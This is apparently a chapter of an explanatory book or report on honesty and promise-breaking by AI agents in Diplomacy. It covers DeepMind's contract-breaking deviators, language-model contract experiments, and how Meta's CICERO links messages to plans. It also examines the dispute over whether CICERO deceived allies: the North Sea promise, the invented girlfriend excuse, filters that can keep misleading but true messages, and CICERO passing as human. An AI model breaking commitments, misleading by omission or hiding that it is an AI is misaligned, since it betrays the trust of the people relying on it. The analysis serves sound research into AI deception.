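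The 53% figure reflects both the effect of a late betrayal and the agent's choice of when to strike. If the Learned Deviator never broke a contract, nobody would punish anyone, all seven agents would behave identically, and each would win one game in seven, or 14.3%. With peace contracts it won about 14.5%, so its breaches added roughly 0.2 percentage points over all games. If it broke a contract in one game out of twenty, the breaches would have raised its win rate in those games by about 4 points, from 49% to 53%. If it did so in one game out of a hundred, the rise would be about 21 points, from 32%. In both cases it would already have been well ahead of the average player before it broke its word.

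A language model can also keep to an agreement on most turns and still be the first to break it in most games. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), models carried out supply contracts written in ordinary English. The customer paid in some weeks and the supplier delivered in others, with nothing to enforce the terms. On turns when its partner had not yet broken the contract, GPT-5.6-Sol kept to it 83% of the time as the customer. Yet it broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. Like the Learned Deviator, it broke the agreement when the other side had little left to retaliate with.

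The three models tested broke contracts first in 16% to 90% of games against cooperative partners, depending on the model and its role. The researchers had told the models simply to maximize their own payoff, so the results show what the models do with that goal, not how they behave by default. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that the partners would meet again, greatly reduced the number of breaches.

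### Whether the deviators lie

All the deviators break commitments, but it is less clear that they lie, because they have no intentions about their orders while they negotiate. A Conditional Deviator accepts a contract because its simulation shows that both partners would benefit from keeping it. It checks whether breaking the contract would be even better only afterward, when it chooses its orders.

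The agent goes through the same two steps every turn and nothing new happens between them, so breaking the contract isn't really a change of plan. Someone who could read the program would know before the agent signed that it was ready to break the contract. The Simple Deviator is stranger, since signing a contract never influences its orders. Either habit would count as bad faith in a person, but these programs use separate procedures to sign contracts and choose orders, and the designers decided whether the orders would comply with the contracts.

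Bachrach and Kramár describe the research as a study of agents that can "misrepresent their intentions", but the experiments show only how often agents break their agreements, how much they gain by it and how others can make it unprofitable. The Learned Deviator became more reliable about keeping agreements when the researchers adjusted two numbers, without any change in how it represented its own plans.

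### Why the punishers might stop

The main result depends on opponents that always punish broken contracts. Kramár and colleagues programmed the Sanctioning Agents to retaliate however much it hurt their own results, and never to break contracts themselves. When the researchers considered letting these agents change their behavior, they found that the population was only near an equilibrium, meaning that some agents could do slightly better by acting differently. A Sanctioning Agent might gain by breaking a contract, or by ignoring a breach instead of accepting a loss to punish it.

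In the earlier example, England's attack on France leaves it 0.02 worse off and cannot undo the breach. The attack may help deter future deviators, but every player benefits from that, including those that never punish anyone. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, an article on the evolution of cooperation, calls this a second-order free-rider problem. Cooperators that don't punish do better than those that do and gradually replace them. Once few punishers remain, cheating becomes advantageous again.

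The assumption that an agent will punish therefore needs evidence. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game in which each could contribute tokens to a common fund. Before each round, each copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. To punish another member, a copy spent one token to take three away from them.

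Three of the four conventional models chose the group with sanctions more than 97% of the time, but they used it almost entirely to give rewards. In the human experiment that inspired the study, participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model punished as often as it rewarded. Several of the models trained to reason at length avoided the group with sanctions in most rounds, including o1-mini, which avoided it in 72% of them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also shuffled the players' names every round, so a model could not pursue a particular cheat as a Sanctioning Agent does. Even so, the results give little reason to expect other agents to punish as dependably as DeepMind's did.

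Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing more games against the same opponents, or tracking reputations across games, could help keep cooperation stable. Either would give an agent something to lose after the current game ends, making a late betrayal less safe.

### Making a breach impossible

A designer who controls the setting can also enforce agreements directly. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes agents that learned to sign contracts promising each other gifts in a game simpler than Diplomacy. The agents were allowed to break these contracts, but they learned to avoid the penalty for doing so. The penalty was automatic, so no player had to give up anything to impose it.

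Enforcement also increased cooperation in a more recent study. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others. It scored outcomes from 0, if everyone acts selfishly, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in the basic games, 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner and could retaliate, 0.70 when a mediator could act for them, and 0.80 when they could use contracts with automatic payments.

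In the simulated market described in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a mediator that guaranteed deals worked better than punishing agents after a breach. Agents completed 8,330 trades with the mediator but only 2,717 with contracts, which did poorly because agreeing on one took several steps.

Diplomacy's rules don't allow binding contracts, so players have to rely on each other's interests and the threat of retaliation. DeepMind used such contracts to measure what agreement is worth, but its results with deviators, agents that break their agreements, are the ones that apply to the game as people play it.

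Even these apply only in part, because the agents can exchange only contracts with fixed meanings, much like DAIDE's proposals. They can break an agreement, but they cannot mislead with a true statement, make a vague promise, invent a Russian plot, or excuse a breach by claiming they mistyped an order. Their policies and value functions were trained without communication and then kept fixed, so the agents never learned to plan several turns around an alliance. Kramár and colleagues also did not test them against people. Meta's CICERO, announced in the same period, negotiated with human players in English, where keeping an agent honest also means controlling what it writes.

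## How Meta built CICERO to be honest

CICERO, which Meta announced in November 2022 alongside an article in *Science*, has two main parts. A planning system chooses moves, and a language model writes messages about them. Because each message is based on the moves CICERO plans to make, its messages should match its moves.

Meta's promotional video called CICERO "fundamentally honest", according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an independent commentary. In the *Science* article, Brown and colleagues more cautiously called its dialogue "largely honest and helpful". The honesty they built in is narrow. When CICERO writes a message about the current turn, the language model receives the action CICERO plans at that moment.

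### From a plan to a message

Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes how CICERO writes a message in four steps. It first predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations. It then refines these predictions by planning, and selects orders for itself and for the player it is talking to. Next, the language model writes several candidate messages based on those orders. Finally, filters remove the bad ones.

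The selected orders are called an intent. If the intent has France's army in Burgundy supporting England's army from Belgium into Ruhr, the message might offer that support. If the intent has France attacking Belgium, the language model should write a message consistent with an attack.

CICERO's half of the intent is the single set of orders it currently plans to give. Brown and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". England's half is a suggestion. CICERO lists orders that England might plausibly give and that a person might bring up at this point in the conversation, then picks the ones best for itself.

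Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, summarized the rule in a Reddit Q&A that the team held as MetaAI_Official. CICERO "always inputs the action it actually intends to take", he wrote, but it may withhold details from a player it plans to attack.

### Learning honest messages from dishonest players

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns. Meta took a model trained on internet text and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online Diplomacy games. Merely imitating those messages would have taught it to lie as people do. The researchers instead wanted it to learn which messages go with which plans, but the players had not recorded their plans, and their final orders did not reliably reveal them.

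The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation, leaving out turns on which a player had probably lied. To find these turns, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to write a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The 5% is a cutoff they chose, not an estimate of how often people lie. The method could also miss lies that victims rarely complain about.

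The second model then labeled every message in the training data with an intent. For each message, its input was the conversation up to that message, followed by an invented exchange in which both players said "I've entered those orders." The invented exchange made the model predict the orders that would follow if the players had just reached an agreement.

Suppose a human playing France promised to support England into Ruhr but attacked Belgium instead. If the researchers had used the final orders as the label, the language model would have learned that players who plan to attack Belgium promise support. The predicted label pairs the promise with an order to support England, so the language model can learn how an honest player would offer support, even from a lie.

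To test the labels, the researchers marked 194 messages by hand with the orders each one described. The simplest version of the labeling model included the right orders for 77% of the messages, and the final version for 97%. Starting with a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue added ten percentage points, the invented agreement added six, and leaving out suspected lies added the last four, or about eight messages.

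Two Diplomacy experts on the team then judged messages from the finished language model in 126 positions, without knowing which model wrote each one. Before filtering, 93% of its messages were consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but no intents.

The method is weakest when CICERO plans to attack the player it is writing to. People rarely announce such attacks to their victims, so the training data contains few examples of honest messages in that situation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that when CICERO's plans were hostile, the language model sometimes received intents unlike those in its training data.

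### Predicting what other players will do

CICERO's planning system needs to predict how people will play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with each of the two usual methods. Programs that only imitate experts play worse than the experts do. If a program learns only by playing against itself, it can become very strong, but people find it hard to understand its moves or cooperate with it.

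Their algorithm, piKL, combines the two. It assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy πᵢ to maximize

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. The anchor policy τᵢ, learned from human games, is a prediction of what a person would do. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's policy departs from that prediction, and λ sets how strong the penalty for departing is.

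The algorithm starts from a prediction for each player and improves it step by step. At each step, it calculates the average value *Q*(*a*) of each action *a* against the other players' predicted policies, and gives the action a probability proportional to

τᵢ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

It then averages the new probabilities with those from earlier steps.

Suppose the anchor policy gives England an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of attacking, and the attack would raise England's expected score from 0.15 to 0.20. If λ is 0.1, the formula puts the chance of an attack at 29%. If λ is 0.01, the chance rises to 97%, because the formula gives England's gain much more weight. CICERO doesn't know which kind of player it faces, so it draws λ at random from a range of values when it predicts what people will do, and it never classifies a message as true or false.

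Because CICERO's anchor policy depends on the conversation, a message can change its plan. In one example from Brown and colleagues, CICERO is playing France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England refuses, CICERO expects an attack and strikes first at Edinburgh. If England says it will leave only if France vacates Kiel and Holland, CICERO keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

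Planning also protects CICERO from simple tricks. In another test, an imitation model playing England gave a 94% chance to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had never agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. The prediction changed because such messages usually follow a real agreement in human games. According to Brown and colleagues, CICERO's planning removes this weakness by also evaluating whether the move is any good.

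### How small a gain can justify a betrayal

Once CICERO has predicted the other players' orders, it chooses the orders *a* that maximize

*u*ᵢ(*a*, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(*a*), with λ = 0.003.

The first term is CICERO's expected score, on a scale where the scores of all seven players add up to 1. The second term favors orders a person would likely give after the same conversation. People usually do what they say they will do, so a promise tends to raise τ for the promised action, which to some extent favors keeping the promise.

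The following numbers are invented to illustrate how strong that reason is. France has promised to support England into Ruhr, and τ is 0.90 for the promised support and 0.05 for an attack on Belgium. CICERO chooses the attack if its expected score is higher by more than

0.003 × (log 0.90 − log 0.05) = 0.003 × log 18 ≈ 0.009.

The average player scores 0.143, so a gain worth about 6% of an average score is enough. The threshold rises only slowly as the betrayal becomes less likely under the anchor policy:

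| τ for the promised support | τ for the attack | Gain needed to choose the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Taking an ally's centers can be worth far more than this. In the earlier scoring example, a leader gained 0.147 by taking two centers from an ally at the end of the game.

The second term also measures how humanlike an action is, not whether it keeps a promise. In a position where people often betray their allies, τ may be as high for the attack as for the promised support. Any gain from attacking would then be enough to make the attack score higher.

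CICERO therefore chooses its moves much as DeepMind's Conditional Deviators do. Unlike them, it plans its orders before it writes a message and bases the message on those orders. The rule for choosing moves doesn't prevent betrayal, so Meta's claim that CICERO is honest depends on the messages.

### Filters against false messages and revealing ones

CICERO's language model sometimes writes messages that contradict CICERO's planned moves. To catch them, a filter estimates how likely those moves seem before and after the message. If CICERO is playing France and plans to attack Belgium, a promise to support England into Ruhr makes the attack seem less likely, so the filter should reject the promise.

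Brown and colleagues tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of the agent, 20 of which contradicted their intents. It caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%) and wrongly rejected 24% of the other messages. With so few examples, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. If the messages in CICERO's later games had the same share of contradictions, slightly under 1% of those that passed the filter would have contradicted its plan, or about one per game.

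A second filter blocks messages that would hurt CICERO's prospects. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter predicts how the recipient would respond and estimates how well CICERO's planned action would do as a result. If the best and worst candidates differ enough, the filter drops the three with the lowest scores, and CICERO picks at random from the rest. The researchers set the filter to drop messages about 15% of the time. When experts preferred one of two messages, their choice was the one the filter had kept in 62% of cases.

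This filter can reject a message for being honest. Suppose France plans to attack Belgium from Picardy with support from Burgundy. Telling England about the attack would let England defend Belgium, so the message gets a low score. The misleading but true statement from the earlier table, that the army in Burgundy will not move, could get a high score. It also doesn't contradict the plan, so both filters could let it through.

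A false promise of support could also leave Belgium undefended, so the second filter could score the lie highly, and CICERO would rely on the first filter to remove it. Brown told Popular Science (*Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*) that the team was "filtering out the most extreme forms of deception", and that the bot would sometimes strategically leave out information.

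Sixteen classifiers also checked candidate messages for nonsense, such as references to impossible moves, and together rejected 53% of them in CICERO's games. They still missed some mistakes. In one test game, CICERO suggested that Italy move to Venice and then objected to the move.

Much of what players say has nothing to do with the intent, which contains only orders for CICERO and the player it is addressing. If CICERO told Austria about an invented Russian plot, the message might not contradict its intent. The researchers considered adding other players' actions to the intents, but richer intents were harder to label and choose. The language model also tended to make up details about its personal life and earlier games, so the researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game".

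### When the plan changes after the promise

CICERO normally updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version at the end of the turn. It can therefore sincerely promise to support England and then switch to attacking Belgium after a message from Italy, as in the change of plan described earlier.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, a Meta researcher, as saying that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab". Lewis added that it sometimes changes its mind.

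CICERO has no rule that makes it warn another player when it changes its plans, as an honest person might. The model that determines when CICERO sends messages takes the conversation and the board as input, but not CICERO's intents, so a change of plan does not by itself trigger a message. The researchers added a rule that prompts CICERO to write to a player when its first plan of the turn involves cooperating with that player, but they describe no similar rule for withdrawing an offer.

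CICERO may even repeat a promise after dropping the plan behind it. Because games allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, the researchers ran each conversation on a separate machine, while another machine updated CICERO's orders. CICERO did not stop preparing a message to England when a new one arrived from Italy, so the message to England could describe a plan that CICERO had just abandoned. Brown and colleagues note that messages could therefore be slightly out of date. CICERO also reused an intent for several outgoing messages if no new messages had arrived.

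Promises about later turns have an even weaker link to CICERO's plans, because the planning system chooses orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model receives orders from a model that imitates what people discuss in similar conversations. If CICERO offers in spring to support England in the fall, it has not yet calculated whether that support would be a good move, so the offer doesn't contradict any plan.

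CICERO also doesn't estimate how its messages will affect relationships later in the game. Its value function takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages. If CICERO attacks Belgium after promising not to, the value function gives the same score as if CICERO had announced the attack, provided the resulting board and recent orders are identical. Yet England has more reason to distrust CICERO after the broken promise. Emily Dinan, another member of the team, said in the Reddit session that the models are usually given only a few turns of dialogue. An old promise can therefore be missing from the information CICERO uses.

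*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later critique, argues that honesty that lasts only for the moment a message is sent barely counts as honesty, since an intention needs some stability to be an intention. The writer Gwern, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that a system can behave deceptively even if each of its parts is honest. Gwern suspected that training had taught CICERO to choose honest statements that later led to profitable betrayals. The language model is less likely to have learned this, since CICERO exchanged no messages when it trained by playing against itself. But the second filter selects messages partly by how well they serve the current plan, so Gwern's broader point applies to CICERO within a single turn.

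These gaps make it hard to judge CICERO's honesty from its design alone. Critics later pointed to transcripts that they said showed it deceiving its allies.

### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August 19 and October 13, 2022, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

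CICERO ranked tenth out of 83 participants by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, so luck could have heavily affected their scores. Only one regular player had a higher average, 35% over 11 games.

The researchers also compared CICERO's final orders with the orders it would have given before any negotiation. Negotiating raised the number of well-coordinated support orders between CICERO and other players from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

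Meta tried to make CICERO honest about its planned moves, but not about being an AI. The website had a general notice about AI research, but the researchers did not tell players that one of them was an AI until after the experiment ended. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass for a person. Nobody wrote during a game that they thought they were playing an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion afterward. Brown and colleagues suspect that the short negotiation periods made CICERO's mistakes less noticeable.

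### Why the designers thought honesty would help

Brown told Popular Science that experienced players see Diplomacy as a game about trust. According to the same article, early versions of the bot were more openly deceptive and did poorly, but they improved when the researchers added filters to make the bot lie less.

Andrew Goff, the former world champion who worked on CICERO, gave Vice a more specific reason, which is that a player who announces an attack is more believable when later promising not to attack. Goff said that CICERO performed better even when it told its victims what it was about to do. This is hard to reconcile with the filter against messages that reveal CICERO's plans, which the researchers added because they expected such honesty to hurt its play. The honesty may hurt CICERO on the current turn but help it later in the game, which the filter would miss because it calculates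 the effect on only one turn.

Adam Lerer, also on the team, gave a different explanation, which *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes. He said CICERO could not judge how much a particular lie would damage its later cooperation with the other player, so it didn't use deception effectively, and the team gave up on deception. On this account, an agent with better foresight might benefit from some lies, just as DeepMind's Learned Deviator found moments when it could break a contract fairly safely.

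The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* raises another objection, that honesty is less effective if opponents know a player will never betray them. Opponents could not see which player was CICERO, so they had little chance to learn how it behaved. CICERO also was not a player that would never betray them, because its rule for choosing moves allows it to turn on an ally.

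Meta did not publish an experiment that compared how honest and dishonest versions of CICERO performed against people. In simulated games against six agents that imitated humans, a version without intents or filters averaged 35.5%, while the standard version averaged 32.0%. Against six copies of CICERO, the two versions did about equally well.

These simulations are weak evidence of how people would respond. Brown and colleagues found that the imitation agents became friendlier when they received more messages, almost regardless of content. Making CICERO more talkative raised its average against them to 50.4%, and removing the filters also allowed it to send more messages. Dinan said that the team had not tested a version without intents on people because it would probably have frustrated them and been recognized as an AI.

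The evidence that honesty made CICERO stronger therefore comes mainly from what its designers saw during development and from the experience of expert players. The league result shows that an agent with these constraints could do well against people, but Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that it does not show how much of that success came from CICERO's messages and how much from its moves.

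## The dispute over whether CICERO deceived its allies

In August 2023, nine months after Meta announced CICERO, Park, Goldstein and colleagues accused it of deceiving the people it had played against (*AI Deception*, 2023). They searched transcripts of its games and found "numerous examples of deception" that Meta's article in *Science* did not report. The journal *Patterns* published their paper the following May (*AI deception*, 2024). Meta's researchers had said in 2022 that CICERO sometimes changed its mind but never lied on purpose.

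Both sides agree that CICERO broke promises, but they disagree about whether it deceived anyone by doing so. The answer depends partly on what counts as deception and partly on what CICERO was planning when it made each promise.

### Four cases

Park and colleagues survey deception in AI systems, from poker programs to chatbots. Their first example is CICERO, which they call "an expert liar". Two of their four cases come from a single game, number 438141, in which CICERO played France.

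One of these concerns the North Sea, from which an enemy fleet can threaten two of England's three home supply centers. CICERO, playing France, asked Germany which of them should advance there, and they agreed to invade. It then told England that it would defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack and added that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and say that CICERO made a commitment it "never intended to keep".

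In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterward it proposed to Germany that they attack England instead.

The other two cases come from accounts published in 2022. In one, CICERO, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the human player of Russia and then attacked. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. In the other, a technical failure kept CICERO out of a game for ten minutes. When another player asked where it had been, CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

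Park and colleagues hold that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. They conclude that CICERO failed on both counts. They also write that repeated deception helped CICERO win game 438141, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. That is possible, but the transcript can't show how CICERO would have done if it had kept its promises. CICERO was a strong tactical player and might have won anyway.

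### What Meta's researchers said

The best-known defense of CICERO predates the charge of deception. In 2022, Mike Lewis said the team had designed CICERO never to backstab intentionally, since its messages matched its plans at the time, though it sometimes changed those plans later. Park and colleagues quote "never intentionally backstab" as a claim about how CICERO behaved, but Lewis was describing how the team had designed it, which is a weaker claim.

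Andrew Goff made a stronger claim in the team's Reddit session in December 2022, writing from the MetaAI_Official account that CICERO "only ever 'lied' by accident". He said the team could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and "genuinely" changed its plan later. A colleague who signed as AM wrote in the same session that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, but does not lie to mislead opponents.

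Goff's remark conflates two cases. If CICERO makes a promise that matches its current plan and later changes the plan, it has not lied, even by accident. If its language model writes a promise that contradicts the current plan, the message is false when CICERO sends it, and "by accident" is a claim about why. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the *Science* article that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, so no one can defend it by claiming that every message was sincere.

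After *Patterns* published the paper, Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Taipei Times (2024). The company called CICERO "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. Not contesting a claim isn't the same as admitting it, and a press statement is a poor place to argue about definitions. Still, Meta had the data that could have settled the North Sea case and did not offer any.

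### Two definitions of deception

Park and colleagues define deception by the false beliefs that a system's behavior causes. Their definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, because they are concerned with the risk to the people it misleads. Their argument about CICERO can be set out in four steps:

1. A system deceives if its behavior systematically causes false beliefs in others, as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth.
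2. CICERO repeatedly led players to expect protection or peace that it did not give them.
3. Those false beliefs helped CICERO to win, which was what its designers had built it to do.
4. Therefore, CICERO deceived those players.

The remarks by Lewis, Goff and AM add up to a different argument:

1. A player deceives with a promise only if it does not plan to keep the promise when it makes it.
2. CICERO wrote its promises from the moves it was planning at the time.
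3. When its orders did not match a promise, either it had changed its plan since or the language model had made a mistake.
4. Therefore, CICERO broke promises but did not intentionally deceive anyone.

Applied to the four cases, the definitions give different answers:

| Case | Deception as a pattern of useful false beliefs | Deception as promising what one does not plan to do |
|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Yes, if such cases form a pattern | Only if CICERO planned to help Germany when it wrote to England |
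| Demilitarized zone | Yes, if England went on relying on the agreement | Only if CICERO already planned to break the agreement when it made it |
| Austria and Russia | Yes, if Russia left itself open because of the agreement | Only if CICERO already planned the attack when it agreed to peace |
| Girlfriend | Yes, on a broad reading that includes imitation | No, because the remark promised nothing |

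The defense's definition has an awkward consequence, because it would clear a player who meant every promise for ten seconds and then dropped it. A person is unlikely to do this, but CICERO recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, so it can abandon the plan behind a promise almost at once. An ally needs to know what CICERO will do at the end of the turn, so a plan that lasts for one message is of little use to them.

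Park and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem, because it can count a change of plan as deception if such changes regularly mislead people to CICERO's advantage. Their standard for an honest commitment is even stricter. A player who tells an ally, "I can't support you after all," has not upheld the commitment but has not deceived the ally either.

Park and colleagues also go beyond their own definition when they say that CICERO never intended to keep its promise to England. That is a claim about CICERO's plan, and a pattern of behavior can't establish what it planned in a single case. In an appendix, they argue that AI systems may have beliefs and goals. On one view they discuss, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is a powerful way to explain its behavior. On another, the system also needs internal representations that have meaning and cause its behavior.

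CICERO is an unusually easy case for the second view. Its intent is a list of orders with a definite meaning, which the language model uses to write messages. Whether CICERO planned to defend the North Sea when it promised to is therefore a fairly literal question about data, which one can answer without deciding whether a program has a mind.

Jonathan May, a researcher at the University of Southern California, rejects the defense's assumption that CICERO's messages reflect its plans. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he says that the messages are things a Diplomacy player has said before and are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". If so, CICERO's promises were neither sincere nor insincere. His claim seems too strong in general, since Meta's experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with the plan even before filtering. But it may well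 be true of some messages, and nobody can tell which from the transcript alone.

### Whether the order of messages rules out a change of mind

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because CICERO made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. This would be strong evidence if CICERO were a human player, because a person who arranges an attack, reassures the victim and then reports back to the accomplice has almost certainly had the attack in mind throughout.

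The inference is weaker for CICERO, which recalculates its plan with every message instead of carrying one forward as a person does. It could have planned to help Germany during their first exchange, switched to defending England when it wrote to England, and switched back before it wrote to Germany again. The order of the messages therefore does not strictly rule out a change of mind.

However, this explanation requires CICERO to have changed its plan twice, both times at a convenient moment. That is believable if helping Germany attack and defending England looked about equally good to CICERO, because a slight change in what it expected from either neighbor could then have changed its choice. If the attack was clearly better all along, CICERO would have had no reason to switch to defending England, and the promise contradicted its plan. Park and colleagues present selected messages and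 don't estimate how good the two options were.

CICERO could have correctly told Germany that England thought it had French support even if CICERO's promise to England had been sincere a minute earlier. The remark looks like the most damaging evidence because, from a person, it would sound like satisfaction at a trick that had worked. But Brown and colleagues explain that the language model receives all of CICERO's conversations, including those with players other than the one it is writing to, so its input included the promise to England when it wrote to Germany.

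The remark still matters because, if CICERO was planning to help Germany at that point, it no longer planned to keep its promise to England. In the transcript that Park and colleagues discuss, CICERO told Germany that England was relying on it but did not warn England.

CICERO's planning also takes advantage of such a belief. Brown and colleagues write that when CICERO coordinates an attack with an ally, it has to predict the victim's orders on the basis that the victim doesn't know about the attack. CICERO predicts England's moves partly from their conversation, which now includes the promise, and then chooses the orders that do best against those moves. So even if the promise was sincere, CICERO would have gone on to benefit from England's mistaken trust. That meets the stricter test from the change-of-plan example at the start, in which France deceives England only if it exploits the false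 belief, but it does not make the promise a lie.

The charge of deception is therefore stronger in this case than the charge of premeditation, provided that CICERO did carry out the attack.

### What CICERO's intents would show

A record of CICERO's intents would help show whether its promise was deceptive. Players write their orders before seeing anyone else's, so France could not wait for an invasion before responding. To keep its promise that turn, it had to order a unit in advance to support the English fleet. If CICERO meant to keep the promise, that order should appear in the intent behind it.

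| Intent behind the promise to England | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Support the English fleet | The promise was sincere, and CICERO changed its plan afterward |
| Help Germany attack | The message contradicted the plan, and the filters missed it |
| Support the English fleet, from a calculation that was already out of date | CICERO had dropped the plan before the message went out |
| Nothing to do with the North Sea | The language model made the promise without a plan behind it |

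If CICERO's intent was to help Germany, Goff's statement that CICERO meant what it wrote would be false for at least this message, but that would not prove that CICERO made the promise in order to mislead England. Goff could still call the message an accident, because the language model sometimes writes messages that don't match its intents, and the team had built a filter to remove them.

Explaining why CICERO sent England the promise would require seeing the other messages it considered. If CICERO was planning the attack and its value filter discarded honest warnings because they would have let England prepare, then CICERO sent the promise partly because it was misleading. Such filtering is the closest thing in CICERO to a motive for lying. If all the candidate messages were promises of support, imitation of friendly messages would be a better explanation.

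Goff said that the team could see what CICERO intended when it sent its messages, which suggests that they had looked at its plans. But Goff gave no intents from game 438141, and Park and colleagues base their argument on messages. ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of Meta's code, includes data from CICERO's games but leaves out conversations with players who did not agree to their release. The public version of a game might therefore lack a message from Italy or Russia that changed CICERO's plan.

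The code comes with trained models, so researchers could put CICERO back into the same position and see which plans it produces. The change-of-mind explanation would look very weak if CICERO nearly always planned to help Germany when it made the promise, and much better if it often switched between Germany and England. Because CICERO's planning involves random sampling and some conversations may be missing, this test could estimate the probability of each plan but could not recover the original intent.

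### The agreements with England and Russia

CICERO's agreement to the demilitarized zone is less clearly a lie than the North Sea promise. CICERO agreed to the zone first and proposed the attack to Germany afterward, as it would have if it had changed its mind. Park and colleagues stress how quickly the proposal followed. In a person, such a short gap would suggest that the agreement was never serious, but CICERO can change its plan after a single message.

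A demilitarized zone is also normally meant to last several turns, but CICERO plans its own moves only for the current turn. The moves for later turns in its intents came from a model that imitates human players. Even if the agreement matched CICERO's current plan, England could have learned almost nothing from it about the following year. It is generous to say that CICERO changed its mind, because it had never worked out whether it would keep the later part of the agreement.

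Proposing an attack on an ally is also not yet a betrayal, if betrayal means acting against the ally. England would have had good reason to feel betrayed if it had read the message to Germany, but only CICERO's orders could break the agreement.

In the Austrian case, CICERO did attack. Park and colleagues write that it "explained its deception" to Russia afterward, but CICERO explained only the attack. It described an ordinary change of plan, in which Austria came to expect a stab and struck first. CICERO's planning could have produced such a decision, since it predicts whether a neighbor will attack and responds accordingly.

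But CICERO's answer to Russia is poor evidence that this happened. The language model receives the planned orders but not the calculations that led to them. Brown and colleagues list explanations for CICERO's actions among the things that its intents could not properly control. Players who have just stabbed a neighbor often say that they feared being stabbed, and the language model had learned from many such players. The fear may have been the real reason for the attack or just a plausible thing to write, and opening the reply with "To be honest" doesn't show which.

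### The girlfriend

CICERO's intents contain only orders, so it had no plan that could have made the remark about a girlfriend sincere or insincere. The language model had learned from millions of messages between people, and a person who returns after ten minutes might well give an excuse like this. Meta's researchers had tried to stop the model from inventing personal details, but their efforts failed in this case. Emily Dinan, a member of the team, made the exchange public.

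Park and colleagues call the remark a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. In their appendix they drop the "may" and attribute the remark to CICERO's goal of winning through trust. The cautious version is better. The value filter could in principle have kept the remark because it was useful, but imitation is enough to explain it.

Under their definition, CICERO can still have deceived the player who asked where it had been. The definition covers language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, because these models are trained to predict text rather than to say what is true. CICERO's answer would be the same kind of falsehood, so it doesn't support the claim that CICERO schemed against its allies.

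The player was wrong about the phone call and, more importantly, believed that CICERO was human, because Meta had not disclosed that it was an AI. The invented girlfriend supported this belief, which Meta's experiment had deliberately left uncorrected.

### Whether lying within the rules is a fault

Some critics of the paper think it blames CICERO for playing the game. In a reaction collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that backstabbing is as common in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker, and said that AI systems have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive. A commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI* compared CICERO to the computer players in the strategy game Civilization, which may attack despite a peace treaty, and thought it made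 little sense to call either one's behavior deception.

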